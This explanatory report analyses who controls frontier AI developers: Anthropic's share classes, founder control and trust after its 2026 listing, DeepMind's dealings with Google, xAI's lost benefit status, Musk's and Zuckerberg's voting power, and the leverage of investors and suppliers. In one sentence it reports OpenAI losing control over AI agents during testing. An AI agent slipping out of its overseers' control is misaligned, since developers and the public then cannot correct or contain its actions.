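Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. It had expected to sell 825 million shares for $70 to $78 each. Demand was strong, so it sold 980 million at $83, which raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy (2026), in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. Including the private sale to technology companies and the extra shares the banks could buy, the total was nearly $120 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 on the second day.

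Investors paid this price for shares that give them almost no influence, as a comparison of the five classes shows.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| E | Employees | No | "Specified protections" |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | No | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
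| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | Only what the law requires |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | No | The election and removal of most directors |

Class T has no end date. Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company, Founder LLC, for 90 days. Class N shares become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. If Amazon sold its stake on the open market, the shares would gain votes but dilute only the 49.9% of the vote that belongs to Class A.

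The members of Founder LLC are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member. Anthropic commented that it is "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder" (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

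### Three votes

Suppose that the board asks shareholders to approve a generous stock plan for executives, and every Class A holder votes against it. Founder LLC casts its 50.1% of the vote as a majority of its members decide, so four founders can pass the plan by 50.1% to 49.9%, even if the other three vote their own Class A shares against it. Four founders can also defeat any proposal that public shareholders support, such as one requiring outside approval before each model release. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally cannot affect a result "regardless of how they vote".

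The public can decide a vote only if the founders tie, which can happen only if at least one of the seven has left or abstains. Suppose three founders favor a proposal, three oppose it, and Class A shareholders vote 60% against and 40% in favor. The Class F share then follows the Class A vote, casting about 30.1% of the total vote against the proposal and 20% in favor. The Class A shares cast about 29.9% against and 20% in favor. The proposal fails by 60% to 40%, as it would if Class F did not exist.

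The number of people who control the Class F vote can also shrink as founders leave Founder LLC. If five remain, three are a majority. The share still exists if only three remain, and two people can then outvote every other shareholder in a company worth $1.5 trillion.

In an election of all seven directors, the trust uses its Class T share to fill four seats, and Founder LLC uses its voting majority to fill the other three if at least four founders agree. Their candidates would win even if the public voted against all seven. The founders could not outnumber the trust by adding seats to the board, because the trust has the right to fill a majority of the authorized seats.

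However, the trust's decisions about one of its four seats can be challenged. When the trust names a "designated" director, or removes that director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report on the filing. Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, can sit on this committee because the trust's voting power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company, which exempts the committee from Nasdaq's usual rules on independent directors.

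This condition matters most in a serious dispute. Suppose the trustees want the board to dismiss Dario Amodei, and the three directors elected by the founders refuse. The trust can replace three of its own directors at will until all three agree, which gives it three of the seven votes. It needs the designated director's vote for a majority. If the designated director sides with the founders, the trust can replace that director only with the approval of the committee or the staff. Employees cannot use this procedure to choose someone else, but a refusal would leave the trust without a majority.

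### Votes compared with ownership

The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, or 1.68 billion in total. Anthropic had about 17 billion shares of all classes when it filed, so the founders owned roughly 10% of its value. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2%. The new shares sold in November reduce both percentages slightly. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the general vote regardless of these changes.

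The founders' voting power is greater still, because their Class A shares also vote. Amazon owned 14.6% of the company after the offering and Google 13.4%, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds about 5%. These are all Class N shares, so Class A can make up no more than about two-thirds of the total. That would give the founders at least 14% of the Class A vote, or seven percentage points of the general vote, for a total of 57%. If they gave away 80% of their shares and the recipients voted against them, they would still have more than 51%.

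Without Class F, a founder who gave charity 80% of a stake of 240 million shares, worth $16 billion at $83 a share, would also give away the votes attached to those shares. Charities usually sell donated shares, so the votes would soon belong to the buyers. Lichtenberg notes that under the new structure a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say in the controlling vote. Founders therefore no longer have to hold on to their wealth to keep that say, which had been a good reason not to give it away.

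It also lets people control the company with little of their own money at risk. Investors usually dislike that, because a controlling holder with a small stake loses little by making a bad commercial decision. For a company with a public mission it may be an advantage, since founders who stand to gain less from a hasty launch have less reason to approve one. But even after giving away 80%, each founder would still have stock worth about $4 billion and would gain $400 million if its price rose 10%.

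### Who can change or abolish the trust

Morley and colleagues list three ways to amend the trust's terms or its rights under the 2023 design:

- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the directors could agree on one, but only until the trust had the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of shareholders could change the terms without the trustees' consent.

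The second route had closed by February 2026, when the trust could elect four of seven directors. The third was meant to protect investors if the trustees misused their power. The required supermajority was to grow as AI became more powerful and the commitment more important. The supermajority required before the listing is usually given as 85% of the voting shares, so holders of just over 15% could have kept the trust in place.

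The charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026 did not contain that safeguard, and loops found no provision in it that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several share classes, so any way of abolishing the trust without its consent had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement between the trust, the company and others, also unpublished, could oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. Delaware law also normally gives a class of shares a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm its special rights. Four founders could therefore win an ordinary vote to remove Class T from the charter and still need the trustees to agree.

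If a shareholder supermajority can still abolish the trust, the Class F share changes who could assemble one. If the threshold were 85% of today's general vote, the founders would need another 34.9 points on top of their 50.1%, or 70% of the Class A vote. The public could not abolish the trust without the founders, even if it voted unanimously. Amazon and Google, which together own more than a quarter of the company, would have no vote unless the law required it.

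The procedure for the designated director is the clearest example of how founders and employees together could overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz reads the filing. A committee that includes a founder can reject the trust's choice if the staff support it. Employees also hold Class E, which votes on "specified protections". If those include the trust's own rights, the founders and staff might be able to change the trust itself. That would be a much greater power than rejecting one director, because a trust that loses one seat can still elect three directors and try again.

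Anthropic has also planned for the possible loss of the trust. Its stated aim is to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. If someone with no commitment to the mission got hold of the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But those only require them to balance the mission against other interests, so losing the trust would matter much more than this assurance suggests.

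Class F will probably end first. The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with three-year terms, and shareholders will vote on one group each year. Class A holders will control the general vote, but a hostile buyer would need several years to replace the directors elected in that vote, and the trust would still elect the majority of the board. Mowshowitz therefore expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to run it afterwards.

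### What the trust is known to have influenced

The trust's visible influence consists of choosing four directors and its own new members. No public account describes trustees delaying a model, changing a safety policy or removing a director. By comparison, the chair of OpenAI's committee has testified under oath that the committee twice formally requested a delay.

The lack of such accounts is weak evidence that the trust has done nothing. Trustees give advice in private, and nobody has questioned them in court. A director the trust appointed may have won an argument about a launch without anyone outside the boardroom hearing of it. If the founders are as careful as they say, the trustees might also have had little to object to.

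We can learn more from the empty board seat, because the trust had full power to fill it, subject to the special procedure if it was the designated seat. The trust left it vacant for at least five months, during which Anthropic rewrote its charter and prepared one of the largest share sales in history. Finding a qualified director with no conflict of interest takes time, particularly at a company that does business with so much of the technology industry. But if the trust had expected to need its majority, it would have had a strong reason to fill the seat quickly.

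Directors must approve a new charter before shareholders vote on it, so the creation of Class F required the board's approval. In late October, the trust's appointees, Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan, held three of the six filled seats. Dario Amodei could hardly have used his tie-breaking vote on a share that he would partly control. If the board had the same six members when it voted, the founders could not have obtained their 50.1% if all three appointees had opposed it, so at least one presumably supported it or abstained. The appointees may well have thought it good for the mission, but they did not prevent a large transfer of voting power to the founders.

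### Protecting the mission or entrenching the founders

Anthropic defends founder control by saying that the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This control might protect against shareholder pressure. If an ordinary company delayed a profitable product for two months and its shares fell by a fifth, an activist fund could buy stock and campaign to replace the directors. At Anthropic, the fund could not replace any of the founders. KSL connects the arrangement with the company's long-standing worry that powerful AI could fall into authoritarian or otherwise dangerous hands.

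Even without Class F, the trust kept shareholders from electing a majority of the board, and a dangerous buyer would have needed the board's approval for a merger. Class F adds protection for the other three seats, along with control of general resolutions and of any merger that shareholders must approve. The best argument for the founders' share is therefore probably that it protects the trust, since outside shareholders can no longer assemble a supermajority to abolish it. That argument depends on the founders wanting to keep the trust when its trustees disagree with them.

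Critics doubt that the public should rely on the founders' suitability. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, objects that shareholders must take it on faith because their votes cannot change it. Shareholders at least chose to invest and can sell their shares, but people affected by Anthropic's models have no such choice, so for them the important check on the founders is the trust.

Mowshowitz thinks the trust serves good governance rather than AI safety, and its appointments support this. The present trustees are experts in global health, national security, economics and physics, and the directors appointed by the trust have run or managed large companies. None of these trustees or directors is known for research on AI safety, while the founders include several of the field's prominent researchers. Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed,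 so they would have to judge the launch with the unexplained test result largely on evidence prepared by the founders' staff. They would be in the same position as the uninformed board in Aghion and Tirole's model.

There are reasonable arguments for choosing such people. The trust's main task is to pick directors, and experience of large institutions helps with that. A drug company's chief executive knows what it is like to hold back a product until the tests are good enough. Trustees and directors from outside the field may also be less likely to share the founders' assumption that Anthropic must stay at the frontier to make AI safer. They would need their own technical advice, however, and the trust's right to request company resources is one way to get it.

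Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when the mission and commercial interests conflict, and recalls how quickly OpenAI's board lost to Sam Altman in 2023. Anthropic's trustees are better placed than that board in one respect, because they can replace most directors without sitting on the board, and neither the founders nor the investors can vote them out. In a dispute over the designated director, though, they would need support from employees who hold valuable shares, work for the chief executive and know the trustees mainly by name. Employees in a similar position defeated OpenAI's board. OpenAI's directors never explained themselves to the staff before the outcome was settled, whereas a vote would at least require the trust to do so.

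## Companies controlled by a founder or a parent: Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Anthropic each have a separate body with some legal power to protect the mission, but Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta do not. DeepMind's founders spent years trying to create one inside Google, and xAI wrote a public purpose into its legal form and then dropped it. Mark Zuckerberg has the final say on AI policy at Meta.

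### DeepMind's attempts at independence from Google

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 magazine article by Hodson, describes a contract that the two companies signed before the sale, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that it gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core artificial general intelligence (AGI) technology, whenever the company might create it. Another source said that all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind declined to answer detailed questions about the agreement, but said that ethics oversight had been a priority from its earliest days.

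Even if this description is accurate, the agreement covered only AGI. Before then, Google could direct DeepMind's budget and products, and somebody would have to decide when a system counted as AGI. It is also unclear who could have enforced the contract. DeepMind's directors would have to bring its case, and Google, as sole shareholder, could normally replace them. The founders or the panel may have had their own right to sue, but the terms are not public.

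DeepMind also depended on Google's money. In 2017 it lost £282 million, and the £54 million it billed to other Alphabet companies covered about a quarter of its staff costs. Its best protection was probably the informal leverage its staff gave it over Google. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis than to Google, which preferred having them at DeepMind to having them at Facebook or Apple. That kind of leverage depends on staff being willing to leave, as OpenAI's were in 2023.

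Health care was an early test of outside oversight at DeepMind. The company had set up an Independent Review Panel of outside experts to review its health work, which used data from British hospital patients. In November 2018 Google created its own health division, and within days it announced that the division would absorb DeepMind's health team. The panel, which could publish criticism but had no power to stop a reorganization, was disbanded as a result.

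The founders kept negotiating for more independence. They reportedly suggested a nonprofit legal structure, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. Google, which had paid $600 million for DeepMind and then covered years of losses, replied that this made no sense given how much it had spent. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that the talks were over, according to Fudzilla's *Google calls off DeepMind talks*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. An ethics board consisting mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead. If this board replaced the 2014 panel, responsibility for the review had moved from DeepMind's founders to Google.

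The success of ChatGPT brought DeepMind even closer to Google's business. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the merger would "significantly accelerate our progress", according to *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*. Hassabis led the combined unit, which gave him more influence over Google's products. But the unit now built the models those products ran on, so it was much harder to imagine DeepMind having a separate legal owner.

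### Weapons and release decisions at Google

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that violates international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a promise against military use when they sold the company. In February 2025 Google deleted the list of applications it would not pursue. In the new principles, it promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, defended the change, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on goals including national security.

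People who care about the public good disagree about that argument, and Google DeepMind's mission is broad enough to fit either set of principles. But Google could switch between them without asking anyone outside the company. Hassabis's support for the change also shows that having a founder stay on does little to protect an earlier promise.

Google DeepMind also makes its decisions on releasing models internally. Its February 2025 safety framework left approval in the most worrying cases to company bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. If testers found an unexplained result a week before a launch, a council could delay it. However, the councils' members work for the company, and Pichai could overrule them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may have its own weaknesses, but the company's chief executive has no right to overrule it.

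Google has also reorganized its safety staff. In April 2024 it moved its Responsible AI researchers into Google DeepMind to be "closer to where the models are built and scaled" (Google, *Building for our AI future*). In August 2026 it decided to move DeepMind's responsibility unit, about 90 people, into global affairs, which runs its lobbying and public policy. The unit tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which also relays a Wall Street Journal report. Staff told managers that the move would weaken their independence and limit their view of what the Gemini teams were building.

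There is a good argument for separating testers from developers who want to launch. But a department that handles lobbying has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results, and the testers still need to see the models early.

In the same month, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, so its chairman does not have the powers of Alphabet's board. Any safeguard that rested on Hassabis's daily authority is probably weaker now.

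### xAI's lost public purpose

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the aim of understanding the true nature of the universe. He registered it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, whose purpose was to create a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its performance every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. As written, this was stricter than Delaware law, which requires a statement to shareholders every two years.

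By May 2024, xAI had ended its benefit status without announcing it. The public learned of the change at least 15 months later, when CNBC reported it in August 2025 based on Nevada records. For much of that time, Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its promises as a nonprofit. Unlike OpenAI, xAI was never a charity and did not have a charity's duties. But its example shows how easily a company can give up benefit status when its dominant owner no longer wants it.

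xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, and no separate body had to judge whether either merger served xAI's original purpose. That purpose is now part of SpaceX's mission, alongside making life multiplanetary and extending "the light of consciousness to the stars". The mission mentions neither safety nor the public, so it would be hard to show that SpaceX had departed from it.

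SpaceX's board oversees rockets and satellites as well as AI. The former xAI division brought in $2.56 billion of the company's $7.8 billion revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026).

### Musk's votes at SpaceX

SpaceX went public on June 12, 2026. It calculated in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Musk would have 82.3% of the votes if the banks bought all the extra shares on offer, which they did. The share counts in the filing imply that he owns about 46% of the company. His stake includes 1.3 billion restricted shares, which he can already vote but will keep only if he meets certain conditions. These shares carry about a fifth of all votes, and without them he would have about 78% of the remaining votes.

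Musk could also sell most of his stock and keep control of the board. Holders of the ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors, and he owns 91.6% of Class B. The other holders have about 480 million Class B shares. Shares that Musk sells generally turn into Class A, so if the others kept theirs, he could outvote them with slightly more than 480 million shares, which is less than 4% of the company.

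OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive in 2023 but could not make the dismissal last. SpaceX's directors lack that right, because only holders of Class B shares can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter in which overseers of investment funds objected that "as a mathematical matter" Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself.

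SpaceX's other shareholders have little chance of challenging Musk in court or at a meeting. To sue on the company's behalf, they must own 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the listing price. At a listed Delaware PBC, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over the duty to balance. To put a proposal to a vote, SpaceX shareholders need 3% of the voting shares and must ask holders of at least 67% of the voting power for their support. They can't do that without asking Musk, because all the other shareholders together hold less than 18% of the voting power.

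SpaceX expects challenges to some of these rules, although a federal court has upheld a similar ownership threshold at another Texas company. SpaceX's bylaws also bar class actions and jury trials in disputes with shareholders.

### Meta's policy on model weights

Zuckerberg held about 61% of Meta's votes in 2025 but about 14% of its shares. If every other shareholder voted to require an outside review before each model release, he could still defeat the proposal by about 61% to 39%.

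Meta's policy on model weights shows Zuckerberg's authority over the company. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take them back. In July 2024, Zuckerberg published a letter arguing that a good future with AI required companies to release weights openly, and noting that Meta, unlike its rivals, did not make its money by selling access to models. In a July 2025 letter about giving everyone a "personal superintelligence", he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. That month, The New York Times reported that leaders of Meta's new AI laboratory had discussed moving towards closed models, which would need Zuckerberg's approval.

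Meta replied that its position had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models. Zuckerberg had said in April 2024 that Meta would hold a model back if releasing it seemed irresponsible. A more cautious policy may well be better for the public, since nobody can take back dangerous weights once they are released. It may also be better for Meta's business, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. Meta's directors may have discussed the change, but Zuckerberg can replace any of them.

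### Reversals, objections and disclosure

The table compares these companies with the two that have a separate guardian.

| Developer | Who must agree to a change of mission | Who can challenge a departure from it | Required reports on the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, after 21 days' notice to the states | The Foundation and two attorneys general | Yearly and public, though none had appeared by early December 2026 |
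| Anthropic | The board and shareholders | The trust, through its directors; holders of $2 million of stock | To shareholders, every two years |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's management | Alphabet's board | None |
| xAI | SpaceX's board and Musk | Musk, as controlling shareholder | None |
| Meta | Meta's board and Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, as controlling shareholder | None |

Outside oversight can slow a change to a company's structure. Two attorneys general made OpenAI keep its nonprofit in control, but xAI gave up its benefit corporation status before the public knew about the change.

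Policies are much easier to change, whether or not a company has a guardian. In January 2024, a year before Google dropped its own pledge on weapons, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy without announcing it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control of the company at the time. To slow such changes, a company would have to put a policy in its charter or require the guardian's consent to change the policy.

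Listed companies disclose a great deal, but mostly what matters to investors. SpaceX describes Musk's voting power and conflicts of interest in detail because they affect the value of its shares. It does not have to explain how it decided that a model was safe enough to release, unless that decision matters to investors. Alphabet was listed throughout the years when the public knew nothing about DeepMind's 2014 agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to disclose more, and outsiders can at least notice when a promised report does not appear.

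### For and against control by one person

When a single founder controls a company, it is clear who is responsible. A government or journalist can hold Zuckerberg to account for Meta's decision to release a model, whereas responsibility for a release at OpenAI might be shared among two boards, a committee and the chief executive. A founder who also runs the company does not depend on managers for information the way a distant board does, which removes much of the information problem in Aghion and Tirole's model. If Lévesque is right that every structure ends up favoring financial interest, a separate guardian may do harm by reassuring people without protecting them.

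Supporters of supervoting shares argue that they let leaders plan for the long term without chasing each quarter's share price, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes. Musk or Zuckerberg could delay a launch and keep his job even if the share price fell. A rich parent company can also make long-term work possible. Google funded DeepMind's research, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, through years of losses. DeepMind later gave away its predictions for about 200 million proteins, which is among the clearest public benefits any of these companies has produced.

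But the same freedom lets the controller pursue other aims too. Zuckerberg kept spending on virtual reality through more than $60 billion of losses, and other shareholders could not stop him. How well the arrangement works depends on one person's judgment and motives, and a stated mission is a weak constraint if that person can reinterpret it.

Musk also has competing business interests. He runs Tesla as well as SpaceX, and SpaceX warns investors that its charter lets him compete with the company and take business opportunities elsewhere. It also warns that losing him could seriously disrupt the company. Anthropic's founders lose their controlling share when too few of them remain, but SpaceX's Class B shares have no such limit. Each share can keep its ten votes when it passes to a family member, so control of xAI could go to people who had no part in choosing its purpose.

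## What investors, computing suppliers and governments can impose

Musk can outvote every other SpaceX shareholder, but the company still has to buy chips and obey the law. Every frontier AI developer depends on outsiders who do not elect its directors, because training models takes more money and computing than a founder or a charity can provide. Few outsiders can invest $10 billion at a time or supply enough computing.

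Investors, computing suppliers and governments get their influence from what they can withhold. An investor can pay in installments and attach conditions to the later ones. The holder of a consent right can block certain decisions, such as a merger, until the company offers something in return. An exclusive contract keeps the company from taking its business elsewhere, and a supplier of scarce chips can serve other customers first. Even an investor with no rights has some influence over a company that will need more money next year. If an AI model had an unexplained test result, these powers would not let an outsider order its launch, but they could make a two-month delay more expensive. In Aghion and Tirole's model, that is a way to gain operational control. Governments can go further and punish a company or compel it to act.

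### SoftBank's deadline for OpenAI

In March 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. About $10 billion was due in April and the rest around the end of the year. SoftBank disclosed that it might cut its total investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by December 31. Investors in the previous round, in October 2024, could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years.

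OpenAI could not meet SoftBank's deadline alone. It needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, and probably needed Microsoft's agreement too, if Microsoft's 2019 veto over structural changes still applied. The deadline gave all three more leverage, because OpenAI stood to lose billions of dollars if any of them held out into January. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October, and SoftBank paid the remainder in December.

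Investors' money helped end the caps on their returns from OpenAI. OpenAI had also planned to end the nonprofit's power to appoint directors, but the nonprofit kept that power after the states objected, and SoftBank paid anyway. SoftBank evidently cared more about what its shares could earn than about who elected the board.

The effect of SoftBank's condition is harder to judge because OpenAI already wanted to restructure. Its leaders expected to need more capital than capped returns would attract, so it had begun planning the change in 2024, and it defends the change as a way to pay for the mission. SoftBank added a deadline and a penalty for missing it. OpenAI's repeated need to raise money created a more general pressure that any large investor could have used.

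### Microsoft's contract and the AGI clause

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI Group has probably fallen from 27% to about 23%, if Microsoft bought none of the new shares sold in 2026. The stake does not give Microsoft the right to appoint directors. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI has mattered more than the stake, especially a clause about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that the two companies have rewritten several times.

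When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". This protected the mission in a simple way. If OpenAI ever built the technology that its mission was about, its largest investor would have no commercial right to it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows what happened to this protection:

- Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information described a year later, AGI would exist only once OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.
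- From October 2025, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI.
- In April 2026, the companies replaced the parts of the deal that depended on AGI with fixed dates.

The $100 billion test measured earnings, whereas OpenAI's public definition of AGI concerns what AI can do. A company could pass the test by selling a popular chatbot, or fail it by selling a far more capable system cheaply. The expert panel fit the definition better, but its verification of AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive rights and, as OpenAI explained at the time, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it.

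Microsoft (2026) gives the latest published terms of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage as before but up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. Microsoft remains OpenAI's primary cloud provider, and OpenAI's products normally launch first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, but OpenAI may now sell all of them through other clouds.

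So if OpenAI declared tomorrow that it had built AGI, it would still pay Microsoft, and Microsoft could still use its models. It is less clear whether Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Under the 2025 terms, those rights lasted until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and the April announcement does not cover them. The question could arise soon, because Altman expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

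In this bargain, the mission lost a safeguard that was already weak by 2026, and OpenAI gained the freedom to work with Microsoft's competitors. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes the company, Amazon had planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI had planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never sued, and then gave up its exclusivity. Microsoft's power over OpenAI had come from OpenAI's need for more money and computing, and it weakened when that need led OpenAI to Amazon.

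Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was greatest in November 2023, when its job offers helped reverse Altman's dismissal. Microsoft could not easily do the same now. It is still a major shareholder and supplier, but OpenAI has other sources of capital and chips. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing, though OpenAI also committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

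### OpenAI's decision to stay private in 2026

OpenAI filed confidentially for a share listing in June 2026. On September 11, Altman said in an interview that the company would not list that year because, "given everything happening with safety", it was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that he wanted to concentrate on what safety and alignment would require and on how the industry and governments could work together. Days before the interview, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had set off public calls to slow AI development. Altman also said that OpenAI felt no pressure to list.

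Early investors usually want a listing because it lets them sell their shares. If Altman's explanation is right, OpenAI put safety ahead of those investors' interest in selling. But waiting was easy for OpenAI because it had just raised $122 billion privately. Postponing the listing also did not slow its models or products. The day before the interview, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on its new model, GPT-6 Astra.

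Altman had other possible reasons. A listed company must disclose risks that matter to investors, and OpenAI would have had to describe its loss of control over AI agents during testing while California was investigating it. Ten state attorneys general also wanted regulators to examine his business interests before any listing. Once OpenAI Group's shares are listed, people with $2 million of stock can sue over the mission. Weak sales seem a less likely reason, since OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had just reported that annualized revenue grew 20% between June and July.

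### Amazon, Google and SpaceX as Anthropic's suppliers

At the listing price, Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic was worth about $219 billion and Google's about $201 billion. Both companies also sell Anthropic the computing it runs on, and Google competes with it through Google DeepMind.

Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing, so it finances a customer that spends much of the money on Amazon's services. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* takes the terms from Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon invested $8 billion through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. A credit facility also becomes available as Amazon reaches milestones for delivering computing, and expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, or in May 2029.

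A supplier in this position could deliver late or favor its own products when chips are scarce, but doing so could reduce the value of its stake. If harm from Amazon cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon's stake would lose about $22 billion. That stake also gives Amazon a reason to dislike long delays to Anthropic's models. Amazon and Google could use their positions to influence decisions about models, but no public evidence shows that either has. Their influence does appear to have shaped Anthropic's share structure, because Anthropic created a class of stock that lets its suppliers hold large stakes without gaining votes.

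SpaceX may have more leverage than either, because it has no stake in Anthropic to restrain it and owns xAI, a competing developer. Anthropic rents SpaceX's Colossus data centers for $1.25 billion a month, and either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If SpaceX gave notice, Anthropic would have three months to replace that capacity. But SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in income, and Anthropic can also leave. Anthropic has reduced the danger by using chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, although moving work between them takes time.

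### How much computing Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's computing commitments differ by a factor of more than five. InterCapital, an investment site, gives the lowest total, and Mowshowitz's analysis of the company's filing gives the highest. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* and Hoffman, Gold and Goswami's *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026) give figures in between.

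| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About $145 billion | Three large contracts known by mid-2026 | InterCapital |
| More than $180 billion | Amounts in Anthropic's own announcements | AllMind |
| $417 billion | Future leases of computing and infrastructure, from the filing | Hoffman and colleagues |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments overall, from the filing | Mowshowitz |

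The lowest total appears to leave out most of one contract. Amazon's agreement is worth at least $100 billion and the SpaceX contract up to $45 billion, which together make $145 billion. The third contract, for Broadcom to supply about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips between 2027 and 2031, seems to add nothing because no price was public. AllMind's total probably combines Amazon's $100 billion with the $50 billion for its own data centers and $30 billion for Azure that Anthropic announced in November 2025. Anthropic did not announce the price of the SpaceX contract, so AllMind's total would omit it.

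The two larger totals come from October, when Anthropic had to disclose much more. Most of the $383 billion difference between them is probably purchase commitments that do not count as leases. A contract is normally a lease if the customer controls a particular asset, such as a building or an identified set of chips. If Anthropic instead buys a quantity of computing and Amazon chooses the machines, the contract is a purchase commitment.

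These figures should not be added together, because they may overlap. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a planned deal of about $36 billion in which a separate company would borrow money, buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. The same chips could then be counted in that company's debt, Anthropic's lease and a supply contract. A headline total is also a poor guide to how firm a commitment is. The SpaceX contract is worth $45 billion over its full term, but Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion for the notice period.

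### Fixed payments and the choice to slow down

A company that delays a model loses revenue but still has to pay for its computing, so a delay costs it more when it has committed to more spending in advance. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% adjusted operating margin in the third quarter of 2026, which implies costs of about $15 billion. If a delay cut that revenue by a fifth, to $13.4 billion, and all costs were fixed, the $1.8 billion profit would become a $1.5 billion loss. If half the costs fell in line with revenue, Anthropic would roughly break even.

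Anthropic could still afford that loss. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing, enough to lose $1.5 billion every quarter for more than 20 years. Its commitments would not force it to launch the model with the unexplained test result.

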